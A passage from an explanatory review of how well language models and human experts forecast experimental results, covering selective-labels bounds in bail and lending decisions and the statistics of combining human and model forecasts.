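This R² is the squared correlation, so it ignores errors of scale. If the changes average roughly zero, Opus 5.5's out-of-sample R² against a forecast of no change is about 0.46, and Kimi K3's is about 0.08. Bansal and colleagues chose the squared correlation because a researcher with many ideas mainly needs to know which is best. Under a simple statistical model, always choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 rates highest gives about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36 percent for Kimi K3.

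Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much a change will matter, because the slopes in the second column are below 1. But they regressed the forecasts on the results, which gives a slope below 1 even for a forecaster who makes the best possible use of incomplete information. If that information explained 49 percent of the variation, the slope would be 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so its forecasts are somewhat too large.

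The last column shows how much results rose as forecasts rose, which is what matters to someone using the forecasts. When Opus 5.5's forecast was one standard deviation higher for one idea than for another, the result was about 0.8 standard deviations higher on average. For the other models, the figure was between 0.62 and 0.72. All five therefore exaggerate the differences between ideas, as language models tend to exaggerate treatment effects in social science, and shrinking their forecasts would make them more accurate.

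The test may make forecasting look easier than it is in ordinary research. Researchers rarely propose changes they expect to do harm, and telling a harmful change from a helpful one is probably easier than ranking several promising ones. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have read about which methods worked. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and kept them private to avoid this. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, so its average over eight competitions is weak evidence of how well it would do on a ninth.

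### The people in these comparisons

Bansal and colleagues did not compare the models with people. In the other studies, the human samples differ greatly.

| Study | People | Conditions | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmejd and colleagues | Scientists in prediction markets | Money at stake; access to the papers and replication plans | One market price per study |
| Luo and colleagues | 171 neuroscientists | No payment; nine abstracts each | Individual choices |
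| Sehwag and colleagues | Probably 39 scientists | Questions assigned by field | Probably one answer per question |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 machine-learning researchers | About $119 an hour; median of 67 hours of work | None |

The markets are the best evidence of what experts can do, because the traders had a reason to be accurate and the price combined many opinions. This evidence applies to groups of interested scientists, but not to a single reviewer reading a paper. It also comes from few studies, especially in the registered test, where the markets' lead over the model is based on 21 replications.

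Luo and colleagues recruited their neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter, and 69 of the 171 were doctoral or predoctoral students. They discarded answers that took less than five seconds but did not reward accuracy, so their result applies to individual researchers and trainees with little at stake. A group would have done better. Each abstract received about five answers, and a majority vote of five would be right about 74 percent of the time if people's errors were independent, which errors on the same abstract seldom are. Even 74 percent is below the models' 81 percent, so the models' lead would probably remain.

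Sehwag and colleagues describe their human group only in percentages, which are consistent with 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates. The experts' accuracy was 8.82 percent in chemistry, 23.15 percent in biology and 26 percent in physics. These figures match 9 correct answers out of 102, 47 out of 203 and 26 out of 100, for a total of exactly 405 questions. If each question received one expert answer, the experts' true overall accuracy could be between about 16 and 24 percent, so it is uncertain how they rank against most of the models.

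The experts may also have been less specialized than the study suggests. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to questions in their area of active research, but they list zoologists as covering particle physics and oceanographers as covering pharmacology. Their description of the recruitment includes neither a reward for accuracy nor a time limit. The 20 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for well-educated scientists answering alone, and specialists with a reason to try hard might do better. Poor matching might also help explain the experts' apparent self-knowledge, because people outside their field can easily tell they don't know the answer.

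Jaffe and Sherburn had the best-prepared group. They paid each person to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and the strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs so they could ignore small differences. These people could have provided a demanding human benchmark for forecasting, with almost no extra work, by writing down the score they expected before each experiment.

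## Comparing errors when some outcomes are never seen

Judges in American courts decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting who would miss court or commit a crime if released. These predictions can be checked only for the defendants who are released, because nobody learns what the detained ones would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes, or labels, anyone observes. Burgess's parole study had the same gap, since his files covered only men whom the board had released.

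Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also release 700 defendants, including 600 whom the judge released. Of those 600, 60 fail.

| Group | Defendants | Number who fail if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 600 | 60 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 30 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown (0 to 100) |
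| Neither releases | 200 | Unknown (0 to 200) |

The judge's failure rate is 90 out of 700, or 12.9 percent. The algorithm's is between 60 out of 700 (8.6 percent) and 160 out of 700 (22.9 percent). It beats the judge if fewer than 30 of the 100 disputed defendants would have failed, but nobody knows how many would have, because the judge detained them. A larger sample with the same proportions would not narrow the range. Scoring the algorithm only on the 600 defendants the judge also released would give it a failure rate of 10 percent, which is too low if the judge had good reasons for detaining the other 100.

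### Cases on which both sides agree

The 200 defendants whom neither the judge nor the algorithm would release don't affect the failure rates, but they do matter if needless detention also counts as an error. The judge then makes between 90 and 390 errors, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved, and the algorithm makes between 130 and 430. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the algorithm makes anywhere from 260 fewer errors to 340 more.

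That range is far too wide because its ends rest on contradictory assumptions. To get 260 fewer errors, one has to score the algorithm as if all 200 would have failed and the judge as if none would have. But the algorithm and the judge both detained these 200, so they made the same number of errors on them, whatever the defendants would have done. If v is the number of disputed defendants who would have failed, the algorithm's errors minus the judge's are 2v − 60, so the true range is from 60 fewer errors to 140 more.

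Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. Directly bounding the difference helps most when there is a lot of uncertainty about the cases that neither side selects.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to decide which missing outcomes are worth collecting. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) describes a test for choosing between classifiers when each correct answer costs money. The researcher can stop collecting answers once the remaining ones could not change which classifier wins. In the bail example, the researcher could stop after finding that 71 of the disputed defendants had stayed out of trouble or that 31 had failed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) extends the idea to the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would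 remove relative to its cost.

### Assumptions about hidden information

The simplest way to narrow the range is to assume that the judge knew nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts. Detained defendants would then have failed as often as released defendants with the same records. That rate can be estimated only if the judge released some people with each kind of record. If it is 15 percent for the 100 disputed defendants, the algorithm has 75 failures, a rate of 10.7 percent, and beats the judge. But judges see and hear defendants in court, and may detain those who seem riskier than their records suggest. If they do, the assumption favors the algorithm.

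Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace it with a limit on how much the hidden information can matter. They assume that the failure rate of detained people differs from that of released people with the same records by no more than a stated amount. In the example, the algorithm performs better as long as the disputed defendants' failure rate is less than 15 percentage points above the 15 percent for similar released defendants, and the two perform equally well at 15 points.

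Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loans at a large Australian bank, which sees defaults only on loans it has made. When they ignored hidden information, a credit score seemed to have a lower mean squared error for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated the breakdown level, which is how much hidden information it would take for this gap to disappear across all applications. Someone who knows the bank's lending process still has to judge whether that much is plausible. Related outcomes, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans, can help set a limit on how much is plausible.

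Sometimes a conclusion holds whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, look for algorithms with the best trade-offs between accuracy for each of two groups and equal treatment of the groups. They place no restriction on how the decision-maker chose. If the data rule out an existing yes-or-no algorithm as one of the best, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the unseen outcomes would have been. They also derive confidence intervals and tests, but these assume there is no hidden information.

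### Strict and lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between judges to compare their errors with an algorithm's. New York City courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. In a method called contraction, researchers take the defendants whom lenient judges released, let the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate matches that of stricter judges, and compare the failure rates.

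Suppose a lenient judge with a similar set of 1,000 defendants releases 900. The algorithm then detains the 200 of those 900 it ranks as riskiest, and 79 of the remaining 700 fail. That is a failure rate of 11.3 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for the strict judge. All 700 outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 700 defendants. But the lenient judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps using hidden information, so the comparison mainly tests whether the algorithm or the strict judge is better at choosing the other 200 to detain. It can't test the algorithm as a replacement for the most lenient judges.

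In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9 percent without raising crime. The algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, which matters because judges may care more about some crimes than others. These figures are less certain than a contraction result because the simulated algorithm releases people whom judges had detained, and the researchers had to assume how those people would have behaved.

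In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) use the same differences between judges to calculate bounds. In the example, the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants should also include about 700 whom the algorithm would release. If the lenient judge releases 690 of them and 76 fail, ten outcomes are missing, so between 76 and 86 of the 700 would fail. The algorithm's failure rate is then between 10.9 and 12.3 percent, which is below the strict judge's 12.9 percent. If the lenient judge had released only 650 of them, with 70 failures, the range would be 10 to 17.1 percent. That range includes the strict judge's rate, so the bounds would not show which rate is lower.

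Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for the exact risk, but it requires a condition they consider too strong. With two judges, the formula divides the lenient judge's extra failures by the extra releases. Here that is 16 divided by 90, or 17.8 percent, which is outside the bounds. The formula treats the extra 90 people as typical of all 700, but judges who use hidden information release the safest people first.

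Ashesh Rambachan has also studied bail decisions in New York City. He estimates that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### A randomized trial of a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that covered 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a signed promise to return.

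The randomization makes it possible to calculate the difference between two error rates without knowing either of them. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants in each group would behave well if released without bail. The judge releases 60 of these 80 with the recommendation and 62 without it, and so demands bail needlessly from 20 people in one group and 18 in the other. If the true number were 85, the counts would be 25 and 23, but the difference would still be two. The opposite error, releasing someone who then misbehaves, can be counted directly. The trial found that the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

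The researchers could not calculate the exact difference in errors between the judge and the score acting alone, because the score alone did not set bail for any group of defendants. They could calculate fairly narrow bounds, since in only 89 of the 943 cases decided without the recommendation did the judge demand bail when the score would not have. The score alone would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. When the outcome was violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall.

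Whether the judge did better than the score alone depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Below these levels the result was ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, on the same facts. It too recommended needless bail more often than the judge did, and it made more errors overall.

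These results do not necessarily contradict the New York bail study, because the two studies made different comparisons. In the cases decided without the recommendation, the score called for cash bail 36.5 percent of the time and the judge demanded it 25.2 percent of the time. A stricter forecaster will make more needless demands for bail even if it ranks people equally well. In the New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by holding either the detention rate or the crime rate fixed. The Wisconsin results are interim, and they are good evidence against using that score with those cutoffs but weak evidence about algorithms in general.

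### Experiments that nobody ran or reported

Researchers can score forecasts of an experiment only if someone ran it and reported the result. Experts usually decide which experiments to run, so the test set depends partly on their own earlier predictions.

In one respect the problem is worse than in the bail example, because there may be no equivalent of a lenient judge. If experts agree that an idea is hopeless, nobody tests it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in child abuse hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Standard corrections for missing outcomes fail when staff always turn down a certain kind of call. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts' decisions where they are consistent, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. They concede that experts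 can be consistently wrong. The method is also unsuitable for comparing experts with models, because it would treat the experts as right about every idea they agreed to reject.

Selection by experts can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose experts consider 20 ideas, correctly reject ten as useless and test the other ten, which all have an effect of 0.20 SD. A model that always predicts 0.20, the average of past results, does as well as the experts on the ten experiments. On all 20 ideas, the model's MSE would be 0.02 and the experts' would be zero. Comparing errors only on the tested ideas leaves out the experts' success in recognizing bad ideas. If some of the rejected ideas would have worked, it also leaves out the experts' mistakes.

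Selective reporting usually favors forecasters who predict large effects. Suppose researchers run 40 experiments, 20 with an effect of 0.20 SD and 20 with no effect, and report all of those with an effect but only five of those without. A forecaster who always predicts 0.20 has an MSE of 0.008 on the 25 reported results, and one who always predicts 0.10 has an MSE of 0.010. On all 40 experiments, the second forecaster is better, with an MSE of 0.010 against 0.020. Models trained on published results may benefit from selective reporting because their training data have the same bias as the test, and so may experts who rely on the published literature. But if journals prefer surprising results, experts will look worse than they are, because they did not expect those results.

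Bounds are harder to calculate for treatment effects than for bail, because an unseen effect is not limited to "fails" or "does not fail". With squared error, however, the difference between two forecasters has a simple form. If the experts forecast f₁, the model forecasts f₂ and the result is Y, the experts' loss minus the model's is

(f₁ − f₂)(f₁ + f₂ − 2Y)

When the experts and the model make the same forecast, the difference between their squared errors is zero whatever the result, so an unreported experiment can affect the comparison only if their forecasts differed. For example, if the experts forecast an effect of 0.10 SD, the model forecasts 0.20 SD, and the effect is between −0.20 and 0.50 SD, the difference is between −0.07 and 0.07.

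Now suppose researchers register 100 such experiments and report results for 66, which is how many of the 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform have results. If the experts' loss is 0.010 higher than the model's on those 66, the difference over all 100 is between −0.017 and 0.030, so the model's lead could disappear if all the results were available.

This calculation is possible only if researchers know how many experiments are missing and what the forecasters predicted for them. Registration lists the planned experiments, and forecasters can record predictions for all of them before any results exist. But registration does not ensure that researchers report the results, as Vivalt found with her registered plans. If researchers released every registered outcome, including those that showed no effect, the range would shrink to a single value.

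Registration and full reporting don't help with ideas that nobody tested. To learn about those, researchers need to choose some experiments without relying on anyone's judgment of what will work. Alsobay and colleagues did this by drawing the 20 test designs for their cooperation game at random, although only from ranges they had set. A funder could do something similar by paying for a few randomly chosen proposals that its reviewers had rejected. The results would show how often the reviewers were right to reject a proposal, and whether a model would have chosen better.

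## Combining forecasts from people and models

A funder with forecasts from both its reviewers and a model can average them instead of choosing between them. If the forecasts differ, their average has a lower squared error than the individual forecasts have on average, and the size of the reduction can be worked out with simple algebra.

### The crowd identity

Suppose three people forecast effects of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 SD, and the true effect is 0.10. Their average forecast is 0.20. Write xᵢ for one person's forecast, x̄ for the average forecast and t for the truth. Each person's error then has two parts:

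xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − t). Deviations from an average add up to zero, so this last term disappears when we average over the group. Rearranging what remains gives

(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. The three people's squared errors are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0900, which average 0.0317. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0.0217, leaves 0.010. The average forecast is off by 0.10, so its squared error is also 0.010.

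The identity holds for any group and any result, whether or not the forecasters are skilled or independent. Because a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. The average forecast can still be less accurate than the best individual forecast. In this example, the first two people each missed by 0.05, half as much as the average forecast.

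Averaging doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares. If all three people had forecast 0.20 more, the variance of their forecasts would still be 0.0217, but the squared error of their average would be 0.09 instead of 0.010. Forecasts of treatment effects often share an error because most people overestimate the effects, so a crowd forecast may still need shrinking.

### Crowds against single forecasters

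In the key-pressing experiment, the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts, so an equally accurate model would be too. Beating individual experts shows only that a model could replace one adviser. Someone who can consult the whole group needs to know whether the model also beats the group's average forecast.

Comparing a crowd of people with one answer from a language model unfairly favors the crowd, because a researcher can also average many answers from the model. Lippert and colleagues averaged a model's answers for 24 effects from an experiment on how people judge men and women who express anger at work. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the third is calculated from the identity.

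| Forecasters | Average squared error of single forecasts | Squared error of the averaged forecast | Variance of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 50 answers from GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 43 answers from GPT-3.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Individual answers from GPT-4 had half the average error of individual researchers' forecasts, but averaging the researchers' forecasts gave a slightly more accurate prediction than averaging GPT-4's answers. GPT-3.5's individual answers had the same average error as the researchers' forecasts, but after averaging, GPT-3.5's error was five times the researchers'. GPT-3.5's answers shared more of their mistakes, so fewer canceled out. A few researchers made very large errors, which raised the researchers' average error, but the median error was 0.09 for both the researchers and GPT-4.

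### Social scientists and 25 language models

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared pooled forecasts from different language models with pooled forecasts from people. They asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models the same questions.

The forecasts concerned patterns in academic writing. For a large set of papers, the researchers recorded whether each title and abstract discussed racial inequality or gender inequality, along with features such as the estimated share of female authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal. They used a random forest to identify the features that best predicted the topic and a logistic regression to find the direction of each association. Before seeing these results, contributors had to name the most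 important features and their directions. They did the same for interactions, choosing from 78 possible pairs of features.

Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for forecasts no better than chance. Someone who named five features would score 0.4 if two were on the list and had the correct direction, and the other three were not on the list.

| Task | Single people, average | Single models, average | People pooled | Models pooled |
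|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Racial inequality, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender inequality, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individual models matched individual people on the first task and did significantly better on the second and third. No forecasters did better than chance on the fourth, except for a hint of skill among the 17 people who had published on the topic (0.118). Pooling forecasts helped people more than models. People's average forecast scored higher than the models' on both single-feature tasks, but significantly so only for racial inequality. The pooled models scored higher on racial inequality interactions, but not significantly.

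When Li and colleagues drew groups of equal size, from 2 to 25 members, the pooled people still led on the first two tasks, so the larger human group does not explain the result. But the people's forecasts differed more from one another than the models' forecasts did, by 86 percent on average.

This score measures a forecast's direction and ignores its size, so the crowd identity takes a different form. Each forecast is like an arrow of length one, and the average of several arrows is shorter the more their directions differ. The pooled score equals the average individual score divided by the length of the average arrow. On the first task, that length was about 0.70 for people and 0.88 for models, and dividing their average scores of 0.411 and 0.416 by these lengths reproduces the pooled scores. Disagreement therefore raises the pooled score only when the average individual score is above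 zero. In the last row, people disagreed a great deal about gender interactions, but their average score was almost zero, so their pooled score was too.

People and models also shared some mistakes, which neither averaging people's forecasts nor adding models to the group would correct. Only 18 of the 98 contributors picked the share of female authors as a predictor of writing about racial inequality, although it was among the strongest. In the gender task, everyone who chose one particular interaction got its direction wrong.

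The study tested forecasts of correlations in existing papers, not of treatment effects, and scored them against one algorithm's ranking of features. Li and colleagues also point out that predicting patterns in text may favor language models. The study is therefore better evidence on how much people and models gain from pooling than on which would forecast an experiment more accurately.

### When a human forecast improves a model's

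Suppose a person and a model both make unbiased forecasts, meaning that their errors average zero. The person's errors have a standard deviation of σₕ and the model's have one of σₘ, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is ρ. A combined forecast gives the person a weight of w and the model a weight of 1 − w. Its expected squared error is

w²σₕ² + (1 − w)²σₘ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₕσₘ

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best weight for the person:

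w = (σₘ² − ρσₕσₘ) / (σₕ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₕσₘ)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The person's weight is therefore positive when ρ, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, is below σₘ/σₕ. If the error standard deviations are 0.15 for the person and 0.10 for the model, giving the person some weight improves on the model alone when ρ is below 0.67, even though the person is less accurate.

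| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the person | Error SD with the best weight | Error SD with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.093 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.115 |

If the person's and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight for the person's forecast is 0.23, and combining the two reduces the error from the model's 0.10 to 0.093. For example, if the person forecasts 0.30 SD and the model 0.10 SD, the combined forecast is about 0.15 SD. Equal weights beat the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.25, so at 0.3 a plain average is slightly worse than the model's forecast. Above 0.67, the best weight for the person is negative, which means moving the combined forecast away from the person's, but few people would trust the estimates enough to do that.

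Adding a second model may help less than adding a person. If the second model is as accurate as the first, but their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because they learned from similar text, the average of the two has an error of 0.097. Combining the first model with the much less accurate person gives an error of 0.093. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports that, in image classification, a person paired with a machine could beat two machines that were each more accurate than the person. A weak machine could also help a person more than a second person did.

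Sampling error in an experiment shifts every forecaster's measured error by the same amount, which makes their errors look more correlated. With a standard error of 0.10, the true correlation of 0.3 in the example would appear as 0.57. The best weight stays at 0.23 as long as all three inputs come from measured errors, because the noise cancels out of the numerator and the denominator. But comparing a measured correlation with a limit based on true errors would understate what the person can add.

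The weight also has to be estimated from past experiments, and there are seldom many. With 20 of them, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.16 to 0.65. A small fixed weight is a reasonable alternative. If the person's forecast gets a weight of 0.2 in this example, the error is 0.085 if the true correlation is zero and about 0.102 if it is 0.65, so the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

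### Combinations tested on real forecasts

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared forecasts by people and by GPT-5, a language model from 2025, for 43 American survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues had collected. The mean squared error (MSE) was 0.0104 for people and 0.0285 for GPT-5, and the correlation between their errors was 0.216. If both sets of forecasts were unbiased, giving GPT-5 a weight of 0.21 would minimize the MSE of the combined forecast, at about 0.0090.

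Correcting the scale of the people's forecasts reduced error far more than adding GPT-5 did. The correction alone cut their MSE to 0.00524, and adding GPT-5 to the corrected forecasts with a cautious rule lowered it only to 0.00510. The weighting formula assumes unbiased forecasts, so for treatment effects it makes sense to shrink the forecasts before combining them.

Byun and Wilder's rule is cautious because it is meant for people who do not know how accurate the model is. Suppose someone knows only that the model's predictions have some minimum association with the true results. Byun and Wilder prove that this person is guaranteed to gain from the model if its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more accurate model or a less accurate person. Byun and Wilder therefore tried prompts meant to make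 GPT-5's errors less like people's. A prompt asking for contrarian reasoning changed the error correlation on the survey experiments from 0.216 to −0.338. GPT-5's own MSE rose to 0.0351, but the MSE of the combined forecast fell to 0.00490. None of their other prompts produced a negative correlation.

On general events from ForecastBench, the errors of people and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963, and combining their forecasts did not improve accuracy. This result is somewhat suspect because the MSEs, 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, are about twice what always answering 50 percent would give.

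Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) found clearer gains in a larger test on events, reported in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* They used 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. A language model has a "replacement advantage" if it is more accurate than the existing forecast, and "combination value" is the improvement from using both. After calibration, the best of the four language models had a Brier loss about 25 percent higher than the existing forecasts, so it had no replacement advantage. Adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones still lowered the loss by 3.35 percent (95 percent interval 1.80 to 4.90).

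Their formula for combination value does not assume unbiased forecasts. They multiply the difference between the new and existing forecasts by the existing forecast's error, then average the products over past cases. The square of this average, divided by the average squared difference between the forecasts, is the largest possible reduction in squared error. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is 0.0055²/0.0235, or about 0.0013, so the best weight lowers the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0087. If the difference between the forecasts is unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, the new forecast adds nothing, however accurate it is.

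The language models helped more where few people had taken part in the market or crowd, possibly because large crowds had already used most of the same information. To avoid relying on weights based on only a few cases, Tiwari and colleagues estimated one set of weights for all sources and a separate set for each source, and gave the two equal influence once a source had 50 known results. More flexible methods did no better.

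They also found that a language model should forecast before seeing the existing forecast. Showing it the forecast first cut the combination value by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An older experiment had a similar result. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd on 31 questions. GPT-4's Brier loss fell from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than using the models' adjusted forecasts.

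The evidence for laboratory findings comes from BrainBench, the test of choosing the real abstract from two versions. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined the judgments of neuroscientists with those of three versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. A logistic regression weighted each choice by the forecaster's confidence. Adding a person improved every team of models, although the person was less accurate than any of the models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer helped reliably. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and questions to keep the gap between people and models small, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve.

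Combining forecasts does not always improve on the best single forecaster. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and 20 language models evaluated ventures before anyone knew the outcomes. Combining the best person with the best model gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone, and larger groups also fell short of the best model. But the researchers identified the best model from the results, so averaging several could still have been safer for someone choosing beforehand.

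### People who consult a model

In these tests, researchers combined the forecasts with a formula, but in practice a person usually sees the model's answer and decides what to do with it. Lippert and colleagues studied this in Auckland in 2023 with 223 people from a university's participant pool. Everyone first forecast the 24 effects from the anger experiment unaided. Then 116 of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4 and revise their answers, while the other 107 could search the internet but not use a chatbot.

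Participants' median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, which was a significant improvement, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with internet search, which was not. The two improvements did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. GPT-4's own median error was 0.09, so a participant who had asked it for all 24 numbers and copied them would typically have done much better than the participants did with its help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which an assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. Some of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about the question again.

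The same pattern appears across many kinds of tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They measured differences using Hedges' g, which is in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The second figure is probably a little too harsh on the combinations, because each experiment compared them with the better of two measured scores, which chance tends to push up.

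Combinations of people and an AI system did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the system (g = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of cases.

Always relying mostly on one's own judgment would be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose people give their own forecast a weight of 0.8 and the model's 0.2, and the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

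| More accurate forecaster | Person's error SD | Model's error SD | Error SD of the person's final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.127 |
| Person | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.093 |

In both cases the final forecast is better than the person's own. But in the first row it beats the model only if the person's weight is below 0.47, twice the best weight. In the second row, a weight of 0.8 happens to be almost exactly the best.

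Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. In one experiment they cite, people classified 81 percent of bird images correctly, the AI system 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. For fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55 percent for people, 73 percent for the system and 69 percent together. Either explanation could account for these results.

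The overall pattern is the same for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, combinations did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 effects where the original study had also tested the AI system alone, combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.35). Vaccaro and her colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step themselves, so the data may contain errors. Few of the tasks involved forecasting an experiment, and many involved writing or other creative work. The results are relevant to forecasting mainly because a forecaster who consults a model also has to decide how much to rely on it.

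### Overriding a model

Letting people adjust a model's predictions can make the final predictions less accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which participants predicted how well high school students had performed, with an algorithm's help. Some could adjust the algorithm's predictions, while others could only choose whether to delegate the decision to it. Participants who could make adjustments were more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their predictions were less accurate.

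This follows from the weighting formula if the adjustments are much less accurate than the algorithm or largely repeat its errors. A person who has a relevant fact that the model lacks, like the sociologist who knew about the broken leg, can still improve on the model's forecast. But greater confidence is not evidence that someone knows such a fact, since the participants who could make adjustments became more confident while their accuracy fell.

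Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can make the forecasts less accurate, but it can also make people more willing to use the model, so the net benefit depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the error standard deviation is 0.15 for a person alone, 0.10 for the model and 0.12 for an adjusted forecast. If 40 percent of people use the model when they cannot adjust it and 80 percent when they can, allowing adjustments lowers the average squared error from 0.0175 to 0.0160. If 80 percent would use the model either way, allowing adjustments raises the average squared error from 0.0125 to 0.0160.

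People may get better at combining their forecasts with a model's if they learn how the forecasts turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants the correct answers. Explaining the AI system's advice was associated with gains when participants received this feedback and with losses when they did not. The evidence is tentative, because the studies differed in other ways and few varied the feedback at random. Feedback is also harder to provide on experiments than on images or hotel reviews, because results may take months or years to arrive. For each experiment, an organization could record the person's independent forecast, the model's forecast and the final forecast, then use the results to estimate the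 best weights and see which overrides helped.
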